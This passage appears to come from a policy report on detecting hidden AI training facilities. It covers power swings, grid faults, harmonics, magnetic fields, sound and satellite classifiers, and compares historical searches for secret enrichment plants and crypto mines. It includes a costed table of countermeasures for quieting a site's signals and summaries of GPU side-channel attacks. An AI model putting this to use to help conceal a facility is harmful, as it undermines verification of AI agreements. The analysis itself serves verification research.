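Hourly power readings show only a large, flat load, so an observer would need more frequent readings to tell what a data center is doing. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* reproduces GPU power readings that show repeated dips during training and irregular bursts during inference (running a finished model for users).

The difference should be greater for a whole facility than for a single GPU. During training, power use would dip at all 12,500 servers in the reference facility together. If the servers handled unrelated requests, most of their fluctuations would cancel out, and the total would vary by only about √12,500, or 112, times as much as one server. A 55 MW swing would shrink to about 0.5 MW. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) also predicts smaller swings from inference, because it may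 involve smaller groups of synchronized servers. But inference servers are not entirely independent, and user demand can rise at many of them at once.

Some training would also be harder to recognize. In reinforcement learning, which developers use to improve a model's reasoning, the model generates many trial answers between updates. This is the same kind of work as serving users, so parts of such a run could look like inference.

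Other equipment can also make power oscillate. Cheerla describes a 14.7 to 14.8 Hz oscillation in Dominion's grid that lasted about two hours. It came from a data center, and the owner confirmed that the cause was the input stage of its uninterruptible power supplies (UPS), the battery systems that bridge short power cuts. At a Meta data center in 2017, the power supplies interacted with the building's wiring and produced currents at 49 and 71 Hz. These frequencies appear when the strength of a 60 Hz current varies 11 times a second. Neither case shows that the computers were training AI. Mishra and colleagues also don't say what the data center with the 0.4 Hz oscillation was computing.

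Steel mills could also be mistaken for training clusters. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) quotes a Texas grid reliability official who compared AI data centers to steel mills because both have "very fast, very large ramps". An electric arc furnace's power draw fluctuates irregularly as scrap melts and shifts, while a training job can keep the same rhythm for days, so a recording of several hours should usually be enough to tell them apart. A supercomputer running a weather or physics simulation would be harder to rule out, since its processors also compute and exchange data in step.

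Nobody has publicly tested how often an observer would be right, partly because the data are scarce. In a discussion published by NASPI (2026), an industry group for grid measurement, a participant wrote that very few public waveforms come from real data centers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes installing power meters and other sensors inside known facilities so that inspectors can check that declared work accounts for all the computing. But it lists predicting a workload's power signature as an open research problem. An outside observer would have to make that prediction without knowing the hardware or the declared workload.

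### What a fault on the grid reveals

Lightning or a fallen tree can short-circuit a power line and make the voltage dip for a fraction of a second. A data center's UPS may then switch the computers to batteries and later to diesel generators, which the utility sees as a sudden drop in demand. In July 2024, a fault in Northern Virginia caused about 1,500 MW of data center load to leave the grid in this way, and in July 2026, another fault caused about 3,800 MW to leave.

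This reaction could help a utility identify a suspicious customer. Once the generators have started, they typically must run for 20 to 30 minutes before the site can reconnect. A large, flat load that disappears after a distant fault and returns half an hour later probably belongs to a site with batteries and generators. The disappearance alone is weaker evidence, because cryptocurrency mines also drop out. Of the 32 events of at least 100 MW that the Texas grid operator has analyzed since January 2023, 28 involved these mines and none involved a traditional data center.

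The largest events are detectable from far away because the whole eastern US grid shares one frequency. After the 3,800 MW loss, that frequency rose to 60.092 Hz. If the effect scales proportionally, losing the reference facility's 189 MW would raise it by less than 0.005 Hz, well within its normal fluctuations.

This sign is also likely to become rarer. Grid operators dislike losing gigawatts of load within seconds, and in 2026 Texas, Ireland and Australia brought in rules requiring large computing loads to stay connected through short voltage dips. A site that complies reveals less about its backup equipment.

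### Distorted power in nearby homes

Ideally, grid voltage rises and falls in a smooth wave, 50 or 60 times a second. Equipment that draws current in uneven pulses distorts the wave by adding harmonics, which are components at multiples of the grid frequency. Engineers express the combined strength of the harmonics as a percentage of the main wave. A common US engineering standard limits this to 8 percent for the low-voltage supply to homes.

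In December 2024, Bloomberg claimed in *AI Needs So Much Power, It's Making Yours Worse* that data centers might be distorting the power in people's homes. Its reporters compared the locations of data centers with readings from household sensors that Whisker Labs sells to detect electrical fire hazards. More than three-quarters of the highly distorted readings came from within 50 miles of significant data center activity.

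A distorted reading within 50 miles of a data center is weak evidence that the data center caused it. A circle of that radius covers about 20,000 square kilometers. Data centers cluster around large cities, where many Americans live, so many normal readings also come from inside these circles. Bloomberg said the pattern held in rural areas too, but distance alone can't show whether the source is a data center, a factory, a solar inverter or old local equipment. Commonwealth Edison, the utility for Chicago, strongly questioned the accuracy of Whisker Labs' claims and the assumptions behind them. A home sensor also picks up distortion from that home's own appliances and from the neighbors.

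A simple estimate suggests that one data center would rarely be enough. Suppose the fifth harmonic makes up 4 percent of the reference facility's current, and the grid could deliver 5,000 megavolt-amperes into a short circuit at that point, which is a fairly strong connection:

Added voltage distortion = 5 × 4% × 189 ÷ 5,000 ≈ 0.8%

This is a tenth of the household limit. The effect could be several times larger if the grid is weak or resonates at that harmonic. Modern servers have circuits that smooth their current, which reduces the effect.

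Later evidence hasn't settled the dispute. Electric Power Group says in its slides that data centers can introduce harmonics on Dominion's transmission system, but it gives no measured levels. None of the 19 field observations in Cheerla's catalog, which covers data centers and cryptocurrency mines, is of distorted power in homes. On current evidence, a map of distorted readings would be a poor way to search for sites, but household sensors might still help confirm one if the distortion appeared when the site switched on and disappeared when it shut down.

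### Magnetic fields around the supply line

Any electric current creates a magnetic field. If a three-phase line at 230 kV supplies the reference facility, each of its three wires carries:

189 MW ÷ (√3 × 230 kV) ≈ 474 amperes

A single long wire with this current would produce a field of about 950 nanotesla (nT) at 100 meters, and the field would fall in proportion to distance. The currents in the three wires peak at different moments, however, so their fields nearly cancel. The remaining field depends on the spacing between the wires and falls with the square of the distance. With wires side by side and 6 meters apart:

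Field at 100 m = 950 nT × √3 × 6 ÷ 100 ≈ 99 nT

Field at 1 km = 95 nT × √3 × 6 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 1 nT

For comparison, the average field from wiring and appliances in an American home is roughly 50 to 110 nT. At 100 meters, an inspector with a good magnetic sensor could easily measure the line's field. If the facility's power swung by 55 MW, the field would swing by about 29 nT, so the inspector could record a training run's power swings from a public road without asking the utility. At 1 km, the sensor could still detect the field in quiet countryside but probably not in a town. A small imbalance between the wires could make the distant field a few times stronger.

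This method measures the current in the line, so it works best if the line serves only one customer. Laying the cables 0.3 meters apart instead of 6 would reduce the field 20-fold.

Inside the building, thick metal bars called busbars carry larger currents at lower voltage. A busbar system that delivers 2 MW at 415 volts carries about 2,800 amperes in each conductor. With the conductors 10 cm apart, the magnetic field would be around 1,000 nT at 10 meters but less than 10 nT at 100 meters. At distances greater than the busbar's length, the field falls faster, with the cube of the distance. A sensor outside the fence would therefore mostly pick up the field from the supply line.

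### Radio noise and GPU side channels

Server power supplies switch current on and off many thousands of times a second, and the processors and data links switch even faster. Some of this energy escapes as radio waves. A radio wave in open air weakens only in proportion to distance, while the magnetic field of a power line weakens faster, so radio might seem the best signal to detect from far away.

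The signal is weak because regulators limit radio interference. Between 30 and 230 megahertz, the usual international limit for commercial computing equipment is about 100 microvolts per meter at a distance of 10 meters. A server exactly at that limit would produce 1 microvolt per meter at 1 km. The reference facility has 12,500 servers, but their noise isn't synchronized, so together they would produce a field only about 112 times as strong as one server's. A satellite 500 km overhead would receive around 0.2 microvolts per meter before accounting for the metal cabinets, walls and roof, which would block much of the signal.

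The satellite would also receive noise from everything else below it. A million household devices, each just within the stricter household limit of about 30 microvolts per meter, would together produce a field almost three times as strong as the facility's. Any large city has more devices than that, and far stronger broadcast transmitters.

Laboratory experiments can make GPUs seem much more revealing than this. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2022), Maia, Xiao and colleagues put a cheap magnetic sensor right beside a graphics card's power cable and used changes in the field to work out the structure of the neural network the card was running. In *BarraCUDA* (2023), Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues recovered the parameters of a network running on a small NVIDIA computer, using a probe close to the chip. In *Graphics Peeping Unit* (2022), Zhan, Zhang and colleagues picked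 up signals from ordinary graphics cards several meters away, even through a wall, and could infer which websites a person was visiting.

These attacks exploit a side channel, an unintended signal that carries information about a computation. Their success near one card doesn't mean they would work from outside a data center. Close to a small source, the magnetic field falls with the cube of the distance, so moving the sensor from 5 cm to 5 meters away makes the signal a million times weaker. At a training facility, the signals from 100,000 GPUs would also overlap. An inspector inside the hall could use these methods to check whether a particular server was working as declared.

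Magnetic sensing from orbit has the same limits. Even if the supply line were infinitely long, its field at 500 km would be about four millionths of a nanotesla, thousands of times too weak for the magnetometers on scientific satellites. Wasil and colleagues list "other electromagnetic signatures" among the signs remote sensing could use, but don't say how strong they are. Remote sensing can work with visible light and infrared, but a single data center's radio noise and magnetic fields are too weak to detect from orbit.

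### Fans, transformers and vibrating ground

People can detect a data center by its sound, without instruments. Bianca Bosker's Atlantic article *Why Everything Is Getting Louder* (2019) describes a resident of Chandler, Arizona, who was troubled by a constant hum and traced it to a data center. He had no tip and wasn't looking for a data center, though he detected it at short range.

Most of the noise comes from cooling fans and compressors. Suppose the reference facility has 126 air-cooled chillers that can each remove 1.5 MW of heat, and each emits a sound power of 100 decibels, a plausible value for a large unit. Together they would emit 121 decibels. If the sound spreads over open ground and the air absorbs another 5 decibels per kilometer, the level would be about 48 decibels at 1 km and 28 decibels at 3 km. The countryside on a still night is often around 25 to 30 decibels, so someone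 might just hear the site from 3 km away. In a city, traffic would drown out the site much closer to the fence. Wind and temperature can change these distances considerably.

Transformers make a more distinctive sound, a hum at 120 Hz on a 60 Hz grid and 100 Hz on a 50 Hz grid, because the steel in their cores stretches and shrinks slightly twice in every cycle of the current. The hum doesn't show that a data center is running, because every large substation hums and a transformer does so even when it supplies no load.

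Fan noise is a better guide to activity because fans speed up when there is more heat to remove. It wouldn't reveal the rhythm of training steps, because metal and cooling liquid take time to warm and cool, so the heat that reaches the fans varies much less than the electrical load. A microphone could show that a building needs a lot of cooling overnight, but this is also true of many factories.

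Pumps and compressors also shake the ground. A common type of electric motor turns just under 30 times a second on a 60 Hz grid, so a sensitive seismometer might record a steady vibration near 30 Hz. In soft soil, this vibration can lose about 63 percent of its strength every 160 meters, in addition to weakening as it spreads out, which would make it about 900 times weaker at 1 km than at 100 meters. Waterworks and factories use the same motors, so vibration could at most confirm that machinery is running in a building that appears to be empty. Hydrophones near an underwater site and seismic sensors that detect digging are separate methods.

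### What it would cost to quiet a site

Companies already try to smooth their power swings for reasons unrelated to secrecy. NVIDIA warns that other grid customers can experience sudden load changes as spikes or sags in voltage. Smoothing is therefore not suspicious in itself, and a cluster without visible swings may belong to an operator who wants to avoid causing these voltage problems.

Choukse and colleagues compared three remedies. The simplest is software that gives the GPUs extra calculations whenever their activity drops. Their version, Firefly, could hold consumption at full power and slowed the main job by less than 5 percent, but monitoring the GPUs used a lot of processor capacity and the extra calculations wasted energy.

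NVIDIA's newer GB200 hardware can instead keep each GPU's power above a set minimum. The engineers tested this on real hardware with an artificial workload, then simulated it on the recorded training job with a minimum of 90 percent of rated power, which raised energy use by 10.5 percent. Some of the signal remains, because the minimum can't exceed 90 percent and brief peaks can reach 110 percent, so 70 MW of GPUs could still swing by up to 14 MW. According to Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes*, the built-in feature lasts only one to two years, depending on use. Choukse and colleagues consider its expected life reasonable compared with a GPU's typical five years. Both sides have an interest in the answer, since Oracle was explaining why it had chosen its own software and NVIDIA engineers helped write the other paper.

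The third remedy is to store energy in the racks while the GPUs wait and release it while they compute. This wastes little energy, but the engineers only simulated it. If the reference facility's load alternated between high and low every 2.5 seconds, a battery smoothing the swings would have to supply 27.5 MW for 2.5 seconds at a time, which is only about 19 kilowatt-hours. It would need much more capacity than that to deliver so much power at once, and more still to hide the start or end of a training run.

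The table gives rough costs for the reference facility, based on typical equipment prices and the calculations above.

| Signal | Where an observer could pick it up | Countermeasure | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power swings | Nearby substations | Batteries | $10 million |
| Power swings | Nearby substations | Smoothing software or a power minimum | Up to $7 million a year for electricity |
| Harmonics | Local grid, to an uncertain distance | Electrical filters | A few million dollars |
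| Field of the supply line | Up to about 1 km in quiet surroundings | Underground cables close together | $5 to $10 million per km |
| Radio noise | Tens to hundreds of meters | Metal-shielded halls | $30 to $50 million |
| Sound | Up to about 3 km on a still night | Sound walls | $2 to $4 million |
| Vibration | Hundreds of meters | Spring mounts under machines | A few million dollars |

With one kilometer of cable, all of this would add less than 2 percent to the cost of a facility worth about $5.5 billion, but the countermeasures are imperfect. A sound wall that cut the noise by 10 decibels would only reduce the range on a still night from about 3 km to 2 km. Shielded halls still need openings for pipes, air and cables, and each opening needs a filter or metal mesh. Smoothing that wastes energy also makes other signs stronger. If it raised the servers' consumption by 10.5 percent, they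 would give off up to 13 MW of additional heat.

Only the power swings look promising for finding unknown sites, and only for an authority with fast sensors throughout its grid. Such an authority can usually also read customers' meters, so the swings would mainly help it decide which large, flat loads to inspect first. An inspector or foreign agent near a suspected building could combine several of the weaker signals, for example by checking whether the field around the supply line follows a regular rhythm and whether the fans run all night.

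The smallest site these methods could find is unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten set no minimum detectable size for signals intelligence or geophysical sensing, because both depend on signs an owner can suppress. A foreign state that can't get within a few kilometers of a site would learn little from its hum or radio noise.

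## What do earlier searches for power-hungry secret sites show?

No government has publicly exposed a secret AI training facility, so there is no direct record of how well these signs work against one. The closest evidence comes from searches for other secret sites, most of which need a lot of electricity. The Soviet Union and Iran hid uranium enrichment plants, and cryptocurrency miners hide halls full of chips from utilities and governments. Enough is now known about some of these sites to check the searchers' conclusions.

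### Reading the Soviet grid from a magazine photograph

Natural uranium is less than one percent uranium-235, the isotope a uranium bomb needs, and bomb designers want uranium that is about 90 percent uranium-235. The first large enrichment plants used gaseous diffusion, in which compressors push a uranium gas through porous barriers. Molecules containing uranium-235 are lighter and pass through slightly more easily, but each stage enriches the gas so little that thousands are needed. In 1945 the plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit, according to the MIT nuclear scientist R. Scott Kemp, quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025).

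A diffusion plant's output is proportional to the power it consumes, so the CIA wanted to know how much electricity the Soviet plants received. Lowenhaupt's *The Decryption of a Picture* describes how his CIA colleague Charles Reeves, who had controlled power flows for the Boston Edison Company, worked this out. In August 1958, Reeves found a photograph in the Soviet magazine *Ogonyok* of the control room for the power grid in the Urals, where several atomic plants stood. A diagram of power stations, lines and substations covered the wall, but censors had taped over the names and meters.

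Reeves started with a station he could recognize without its name. The Kama hydroelectric station had 24 small generators, which made its panel unusually long, and a diagram in a trade journal showed how its power lines were connected. Soviet publications also reported two 220-kilovolt lines from Kama to a substation serving the city of Sverdlovsk. Reeves could name the next panels by following these lines across the wall. He guessed that certain dots stood for generators, which gave eight at one station and five at another. A British delegation had visited both stations in 1957 and reported the same numbers.

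Some large substations were not needed to serve any city, which pointed to the atomic sites. But the edge of the photograph cut off part of the network. A book celebrating 40 years of electric power in the Urals mentioned a 102-mile line from a power station at Nizhnyaya Tura, supposedly to Sverdlovsk. Reeves measured 102 miles along the railroad and reached Verkh Neyvinsk, the site of a diffusion plant. He traced other lines by the gaps they left in the forest, using photographs from reconnaissance balloons. Photographs from one balloon, recovered from the water in Iceland, showed that the line from Nizhnyaya Tura bypassed a large industrial city.

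Reeves concluded that ten high-voltage lines supplied Verkh Neyvinsk. In April 1959 he used the lines and the generators that fed them to estimate its power at 1,000 MW, plus or minus 15 percent. Three months later, a U-2 spy plane photographed the plant, and a detailed study of the pictures suggested that his estimate was about 10 percent too high. The U-2 figure was also an estimate, but it came from largely separate evidence.

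This was more a success in measurement than in search, because the CIA already knew or suspected where the atomic sites were. Reeves also needed 103 references from Soviet publications, about 25 local photographs, and reports from foreign delegations and returned prisoners of war. His margin of error of 150 MW was nearly as large as the reference facility's demand, so a facility of that size sharing the plant's power supply could have gone unnoticed. The power figures also didn't always show what a site was for. Reeves estimated that up to 100 MW went to a closed complex near Nizhnyaya Tura, but he couldn't determine that it made and stored nuclear weapons.

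US analysts also tried to find an unknown site by tracing power use. A report by the National Photographic Interpretation Center (1961) responded to a request to look south of Sverdlovsk for new industries that might explain a large demand for power. A grid authority searching for an AI facility would do much the same, but would also have meter readings. Even good photographs could take a long time to interpret. The CIA's *Mission to Birch Woods* says that U-2 pictures of atomic plants took months to analyze because Soviet engineers had developed their own designs.

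### Diffusion plants from orbit

Diffusion plants were also large and hot enough for satellites to show whether they were running. In *Using commercial imaging satellites to detect the operation of plutonium-production reactors*, Zhang and von Hippel (2000) used declassified spy-satellite pictures to show that commercial satellites with one-meter resolution could detect vapor plumes from large cooling towers.

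Bernstein (2001), in *Monitoring Large Enrichment Plants Using Thermal Imagery from Commercial Satellites*, tested heat as a sign at a known enrichment plant in Portsmouth, Ohio. Clouds and damage ruled out all but 50 of about 200 Landsat images taken over ten years, and he analyzed two of the 50. Each of the plant's three main buildings covered more than 11 hectares, so they stood out as warm even in pixels 120 meters wide. Between the two images, the operator had shut down 85 to 90 percent of the stages in one building. Its roof looked cooler than the others in the later image, but the data were too poor for a firm conclusion.

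The result applies only partly to AI data centers. The air under Portsmouth's roofs was about 60 °C, which warmed the roofs, while a data center sends most of its heat out through separate cooling equipment. Bernstein also concluded that thermal images at this resolution were not reliable enough to verify a treaty on their own, even for very large plants, because wind can cool the roofs and a government can hide the heat.

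### How centrifuges removed the signal

A gas centrifuge separates the isotopes by spinning the uranium gas very fast, which pushes the heavier molecules toward the wall. Each stage enriches the gas far more than a diffusion stage does, so a plant needs fewer stages and much less electricity. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units (SWU), and making enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb takes about 5,000 SWU. The table combines figures from Bernstein and from a 2008 Physics Today article that Kemp co-wrote.

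| | Gaseous diffusion | Gas centrifuges |
|---|---|---|
| Change in isotope ratio per stage | At most 0.4% | 20 to 50% |
| Stages to reach weapons grade | About 4,000 at Portsmouth | 30 to 40 |
| Electricity per SWU | About 2,400 kWh | About 240 kWh |
| Power per square meter of plant | 10,000 W | 160 W |

The figure of 240 kWh follows from Bernstein's statement that centrifuges use about ten times less energy, and it is probably too high for modern machines, which need nearer 50. At 240 kWh, a plant that makes enough uranium for one bomb a year draws an average of 137 kW:

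5,000 SWU × 240 kWh ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 137 kW

That is about as much as 13 of the 12,500 servers in the reference facility use. In the passage Milan quotes, Kemp writes that such a plant would fit in a high-school cafeteria, run on a single diesel generator and cost as little as $20 million.

In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) uses the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries to argue that nearly every country could now build basic centrifuges without foreign help. He also argues that detecting a secret program is "enormously difficult". According to Physics Today, a centrifuge plant uses about as much power for its size as an average food services facility, so infrared images can't find it. It can look like any other industrial building, and it leaks so little gas that sensors more than a few kilometers away would detect nothing.

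Radio signals have a similarly short range. Habib (2007), in *Estimation of the Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant*, used a model to estimate that the unshielded motors of 1,000 centrifuges should be detectable from 0.5 to 3 km away. A searcher would already have to be close to the plant to detect them.

Kemp's pessimism doesn't apply directly to the reference facility, which uses more than a thousand times as much power as his cafeteria-sized plant. If the facility covers 10 hectares, it uses 1,900 watts per square meter, about 12 times the figure for centrifuges but a fifth of the figure for diffusion. His argument would be more relevant if developers learned to train dangerous models with far less computing.

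An AI facility is harder to identify than a centrifuge plant in one respect, because nothing that leaves a data center is as specific to AI as uranyl fluoride is to uranium processing. In MIT News' *Explained*, Kemp proposes a network of cheap sensors to detect this dust, which forms when uranium gas leaks into damp air and comes only from uranium processing.

### The tunnels at Fordow

Iran had worked on centrifuges in secret for more than 15 years when outside sources revealed the program in 2002. US intelligence agencies then looked for further sites and found one, now known as Fordow, in a mountain near Qom. An intelligence official says in Fox News' *U.S. Officials Found Clues Revealing Iran Nuclear Site* that spy satellites had shown telltale digging, but this was one of several sources of intelligence.

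Digging alone couldn't show what the tunnels were for. A State Department spokesman, quoted in Iran Watch's *Remarks by Department Spokesperson Ian Kelley on Iranian Nuclear Facility (Excerpts)* (2009), said the United States had watched the site "for several years". But US officials said information from 2009 made them more confident that the site was for enriching uranium. They announced the site that September.

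Outside researchers then found the site within days. The Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), a US research group, published two candidates on the day of the announcement in *Satellite Imagery of Two Possible Sites of the Qom Enrichment Facility* (2009). Both were tunnel complexes in military compounds 30 to 40 km from Qom. Two days later, ISIS's *New Satellite Imagery of Suspected Gas Centrifuge Site Near Qom, Iran* (2009) correctly named one of them as the most likely site. This was a cued search with a very good cue. Commercial satellites had photographed the tunnels since 2004, but the images meant little until someone said there was an enrichment plant near Qom.

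Old images also helped date the work. ISIS's *New Satellite Image Further Narrows Fordow Construction Start Date* reports no construction activity on June 10, 2006. By June 17, 2007, large amounts of building material lay beside two tunnel entrances. ISIS concluded that construction of the enrichment plant had begun between those dates.

The images were less reliable as evidence of purpose. Brannan (2009), in *Qom Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Site in Iran May Have Been Re-purposed*, judged from pictures taken in 2004 and 2005 that Fordow had begun as an ordinary military tunnel that Iran later converted. But according to FDD (2019), a Washington think tank that favors a hard line on Iran, Iranian documents that came to light in 2018 show that the weapons program had designed the site to make weapons-grade uranium for at least one or two bombs a year. Iran halted that program in 2003,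 so the tunnels in the pictures were probably meant for enrichment from the start.

Heat and power use would have done little to reveal Fordow. US officials expected it to hold about 3,000 centrifuges. Iran's basic model produces roughly one separative work unit (SWU) a year, so at 240 kWh per SWU, 3,000 of them would draw about 80 kW. Even if the real plant needed several times as much, that would be less than 1 percent of the reference facility's power. An AI project inside the same mountain would have had to hide the same digging, along with far more electricity use and cooling.

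Experts may remain unsure about a candidate site after finding it. Government experts were still debating a suspected centrifuge plant at Kangsong, North Korea, while they were scrutinizing it (ISIS 2018).

### Counting cryptocurrency mines

Cryptocurrency mines resemble AI facilities more closely than uranium plants do. Most aren't secret, so a country should be able to count them fairly easily. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) tried to count them and published its results in *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024).

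The EIA identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites. The often-quoted capacity of 10,275 MW covers only the 101 sites for which it found a maximum power figure, an average of about 102 MW each. It had both a location and a capacity for just 52. Its listed sources were trade publications, company financial reports, news articles, internet searches, and miners' answers to letters from members of Congress. The count therefore shows how much an agency can learn from public statements, but it is little evidence of what satellites or meters could find.

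To check its total, the EIA used a University of Cambridge estimate of the electricity used by bitcoin mining worldwide. If 38 percent of that mining took place in the United States, American miners used 25 to 91 terawatt-hours in 2023. The sites on the EIA's own list would use about 70 terawatt-hours a year if they ran at 80 percent of capacity. That falls within the Cambridge range, but the range is so wide that the list could still omit many mines.

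Cryptocurrency miners have to submit their results to a public network to earn money, so outsiders can estimate the combined computing speed of all miners, including hidden ones. No such check exists for secret AI training, because a training cluster doesn't have to send anything to anyone outside.

The EIA says cryptocurrency mines are hard to track because they range from single computers to huge halls, move to wherever power is cheap, and often have no available consumption data even when their location is known. Truthout's *Crypto Mining May Use More Electricity Than the Entire State of Washington* adds that small mines often need no local permits and that large ones may have private contracts with utilities. A large AI cluster is less mobile, but its owner can sign a private power contract just as easily.

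Records from five small power plants in Montana, New York and Pennsylvania show that generation rose sharply from 2021, when miners moved in, and that the plants used a growing share of the electricity on site. An AI facility attached to an existing power station could produce the same pattern. But the EIA knew from news and company reports that miners were at these plants before it examined the data, so this wasn't a blind search either.

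The agency planned to replace its estimates with a mandatory monthly survey in 2024 but dropped the survey after the mining industry sued, so its power to demand answers was of limited use. In 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* still listed better tracking of mines as an option for the federal government.

Bans have also been difficult to enforce. China outlawed mining in 2021, and the Cambridge researchers' estimate of its share of world bitcoin mining fell to zero that summer. By January 2022 the estimate was back to about a fifth. It relies on miners' internet addresses, which they can disguise, so the true share could be higher or lower.

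### Malaysia's search for stolen power

Malaysia has run one of the largest physical searches, aimed at cryptocurrency miners who steal electricity. The national utility, Tenaga Nasional, compares the power passing through a local transformer with the total on the customer meters it supplies, because theft appears as a gap between the two. Search teams fly drones with thermal cameras to look for unusually warm buildings, and inspectors follow up on the ground with handheld sensors.

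In November 2025, Malaysia's energy ministry said that the utility had found 13,827 premises with illegal mining since 2020 and had lost about 4.6 billion ringgit, or $1.1 billion. At a price of 0.45 ringgit per kilowatt-hour, that is about 10 terawatt-hours, an average of roughly 200 MW. Together, the thieves used about as much power as the reference facility, but they were spread across thousands of shops and houses. The ministry's figures show that a utility can find very small mines, but nobody knows how many it missed.

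The best method in this campaign, comparing the power leaving a transformer with the power recorded by customers' meters, detects only theft. If an AI project paid for all its power, the readings would match, and the utility would have to ask why the customer uses so much. The drones would still be useful where they have permission to fly.

### Short-lived chips and missing cases

AI projects face more time pressure than uranium programs. Iran began building the enrichment plant at Fordow by mid-2007 but did not start enriching there until around the end of 2011, partly because the site's exposure disrupted its plans. Its centrifuges were based on a 1970s design that still worked as well as ever. At their recent rate of improvement, new AI chips would do about eight times as much computation with the same power after four and a half years. Someone hiding an AI facility therefore has a strong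 reason to build fast, and fast construction requires many workers, deliveries and visible equipment at once.

Anyone searching for an AI training facility also has less time. Reeves took about eight months to estimate the power of a plant whose location he roughly knew, and that plant went on running for years. A training run can finish within a few months, and the owner can then copy the model onto a few drives and take it elsewhere. A search that takes nine months may find the building and the chips only after the model has been trained and moved.

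These cases can't give a success rate, because the record leaves out sites that nobody has found. Some misses came to light only decades later. In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union opened a large centrifuge plant at Verkh Neyvinsk, the site Reeves had studied, and didn't publicly acknowledge the technology until the late 1980s.

High power use has not always led to discovery either. Iraq had a secret program that enriched uranium with giant electromagnets, a method that takes even more electricity than diffusion. Allied aircraft bombed its main site, Tarmiya, during the 1991 Gulf War without knowing what it was for. Inspectors uncovered the program because Iraq lost the war and had to admit them. Similar sites could exist in countries where neither has happened.

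## How small a facility can a search still find?

How small a site a search can find depends heavily on whether the searchers already have a clue to its location. The CIA knew roughly where the Soviet diffusion plants were, and outside researchers found Fordow only after officials had said it was near Qom. Malaysian inspectors catch cryptocurrency miners in single shops because they can trace missing power to the right transformer. Without that clue, they would have to find the same shop among hundreds of thousands.

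### Most known sites came with a tip

Epoch AI learns of data centers from company announcements, news outlets, other organizations' databases, social media posts and its own earlier research. For example, Stargate Abilene was already in its older list of GPU clusters, and the firm Aterio reported the developer Crusoe's Goodnight data center. Epoch AI usually turns to satellite images afterwards, to locate and measure the site. The Amazon and Microsoft sites in New Albany are exceptions, but its researchers noticed them after a tip about Meta had led them to that business park. Epoch AI doesn't publish how many sites it found by each route.

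A tip isn't always enough to find a site in images, even when nobody is trying to hide it. If the researchers know only the city or county and can't spot the building, they use AI tools to search for documents, and a permit often gives them a more precise address.

A wide-area search starts without a known county or a permit. At the low end of commercial prices, about $15 per square kilometer, one set of sharp images covering all 9.6 million square kilometers of China would cost about $144 million. A government could afford that, though it would probably have its own satellites anyway, and it could skip deserts and mountains without power lines. The best public example of a successful wide-area search is the nitrogen dioxide search that ranked Southaven first in the United States. But the signal there came from turbines totaling more than a gigawatt, most of them without pollution controls.

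### What Epoch AI's database leaves out

Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity for December 3, 2026, based on comparing the capacity of the sites in the database with the total implied by its data on chip sales. The estimate's 90 percent confidence interval is 30 to 79 percent, which leaves 21 to 70 percent of capacity missing from the database.

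Most of the missing capacity is probably uncatalogued rather than hidden, because Epoch AI concentrates on large sites that opened recently. If a university had 500 chips in its basement or a company had 2,000 in a rented hall, those chips would count toward the sales total but might never appear in the database. Other sites are so obscure that they appear in no news story, rumor or database.

The share was 15 percent in November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. It tripled in 13 months, probably because Epoch AI researched more sites and companies opened very large new ones. Both could happen without anyone uncovering a secret facility. But a low coverage figure can't show that secret facilities are rare either, because the data don't distinguish them from obscure ones.

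Koopmanschap and Barten use chip sales to estimate how large a hidden cluster could be. Of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips in the Epoch AI data they used, 15.7 million have a known corporate owner. About 1.1 million of the rest are in China, and about 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers. They expect that investigators could trace much of this remainder, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

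A million chips is ten times as many as in the reference facility, so the bound is loose. It is also not strict, because purchase records don't show which building a chip is in. A government could take chips from a company whose purchases are fully documented, and those chips would still count as traced.

### Clymer's satellite classifier

The most specific public evidence on size comes from Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher who in 2025 built a classifier, a program that sorts examples into data centers and everything else. Koopmanschap and Barten, who use his results to judge what satellite surveillance can find, report that the classifier recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. Those four had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW, and Clymer had labeled one of the two smallest as a small university cluster.

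The classifier missed every site below 10 MW, and the largest site it missed was 3.2 MW, so the sample contained no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW. The result therefore doesn't establish that detection begins at 10 MW, and the real limit could be 4 MW or 9 MW. There were also only four misses, and a classifier that catches half of all small sites would miss four in a row about 6 percent of the time.

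The perfect score above 10 MW is hard to interpret for a different reason. Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many large sites the sample contained. If a classifier finds all *n* sites in a test, the highest miss rate that is still compatible with the result at 95 percent confidence is:

Highest miss rate = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

If a search finds all 10 sites in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. With a perfect score on 30 sites the limit is 10 percent, and on 100 sites it is 3 percent. A perfect score on 10 sites would therefore be weak reassurance for a treaty. Such a test also uses only sites that were already known, and disguised sites may look different.

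Koopmanschap and Barten also give no false-positive rate, which is the share of ordinary buildings that the classifier mistakes for data centers. Without that rate, nobody can judge how useful the classifier would be for searching a country, because a program could find every data center by labeling every building as one.

### A million candidate buildings

Suppose a country has a million buildings large enough to hold a data center, and ten of them are secret AI facilities. A classifier finds all ten but wrongly flags 1 percent of the others:

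False alarms = 1% × 999,990 ≈ 10,000

Share of alarms that are real = 10 ÷ 10,010 ≈ 0.1%

An inspector who visited the flagged buildings in random order would find one secret facility per thousand visits. This is a base-rate problem: the classifier correctly classifies 99 percent of ordinary buildings, but there are so many of them that its false alarms far outnumber the real sites. For half the alarms to be real, it could wrongly flag only one ordinary building in 100,000.

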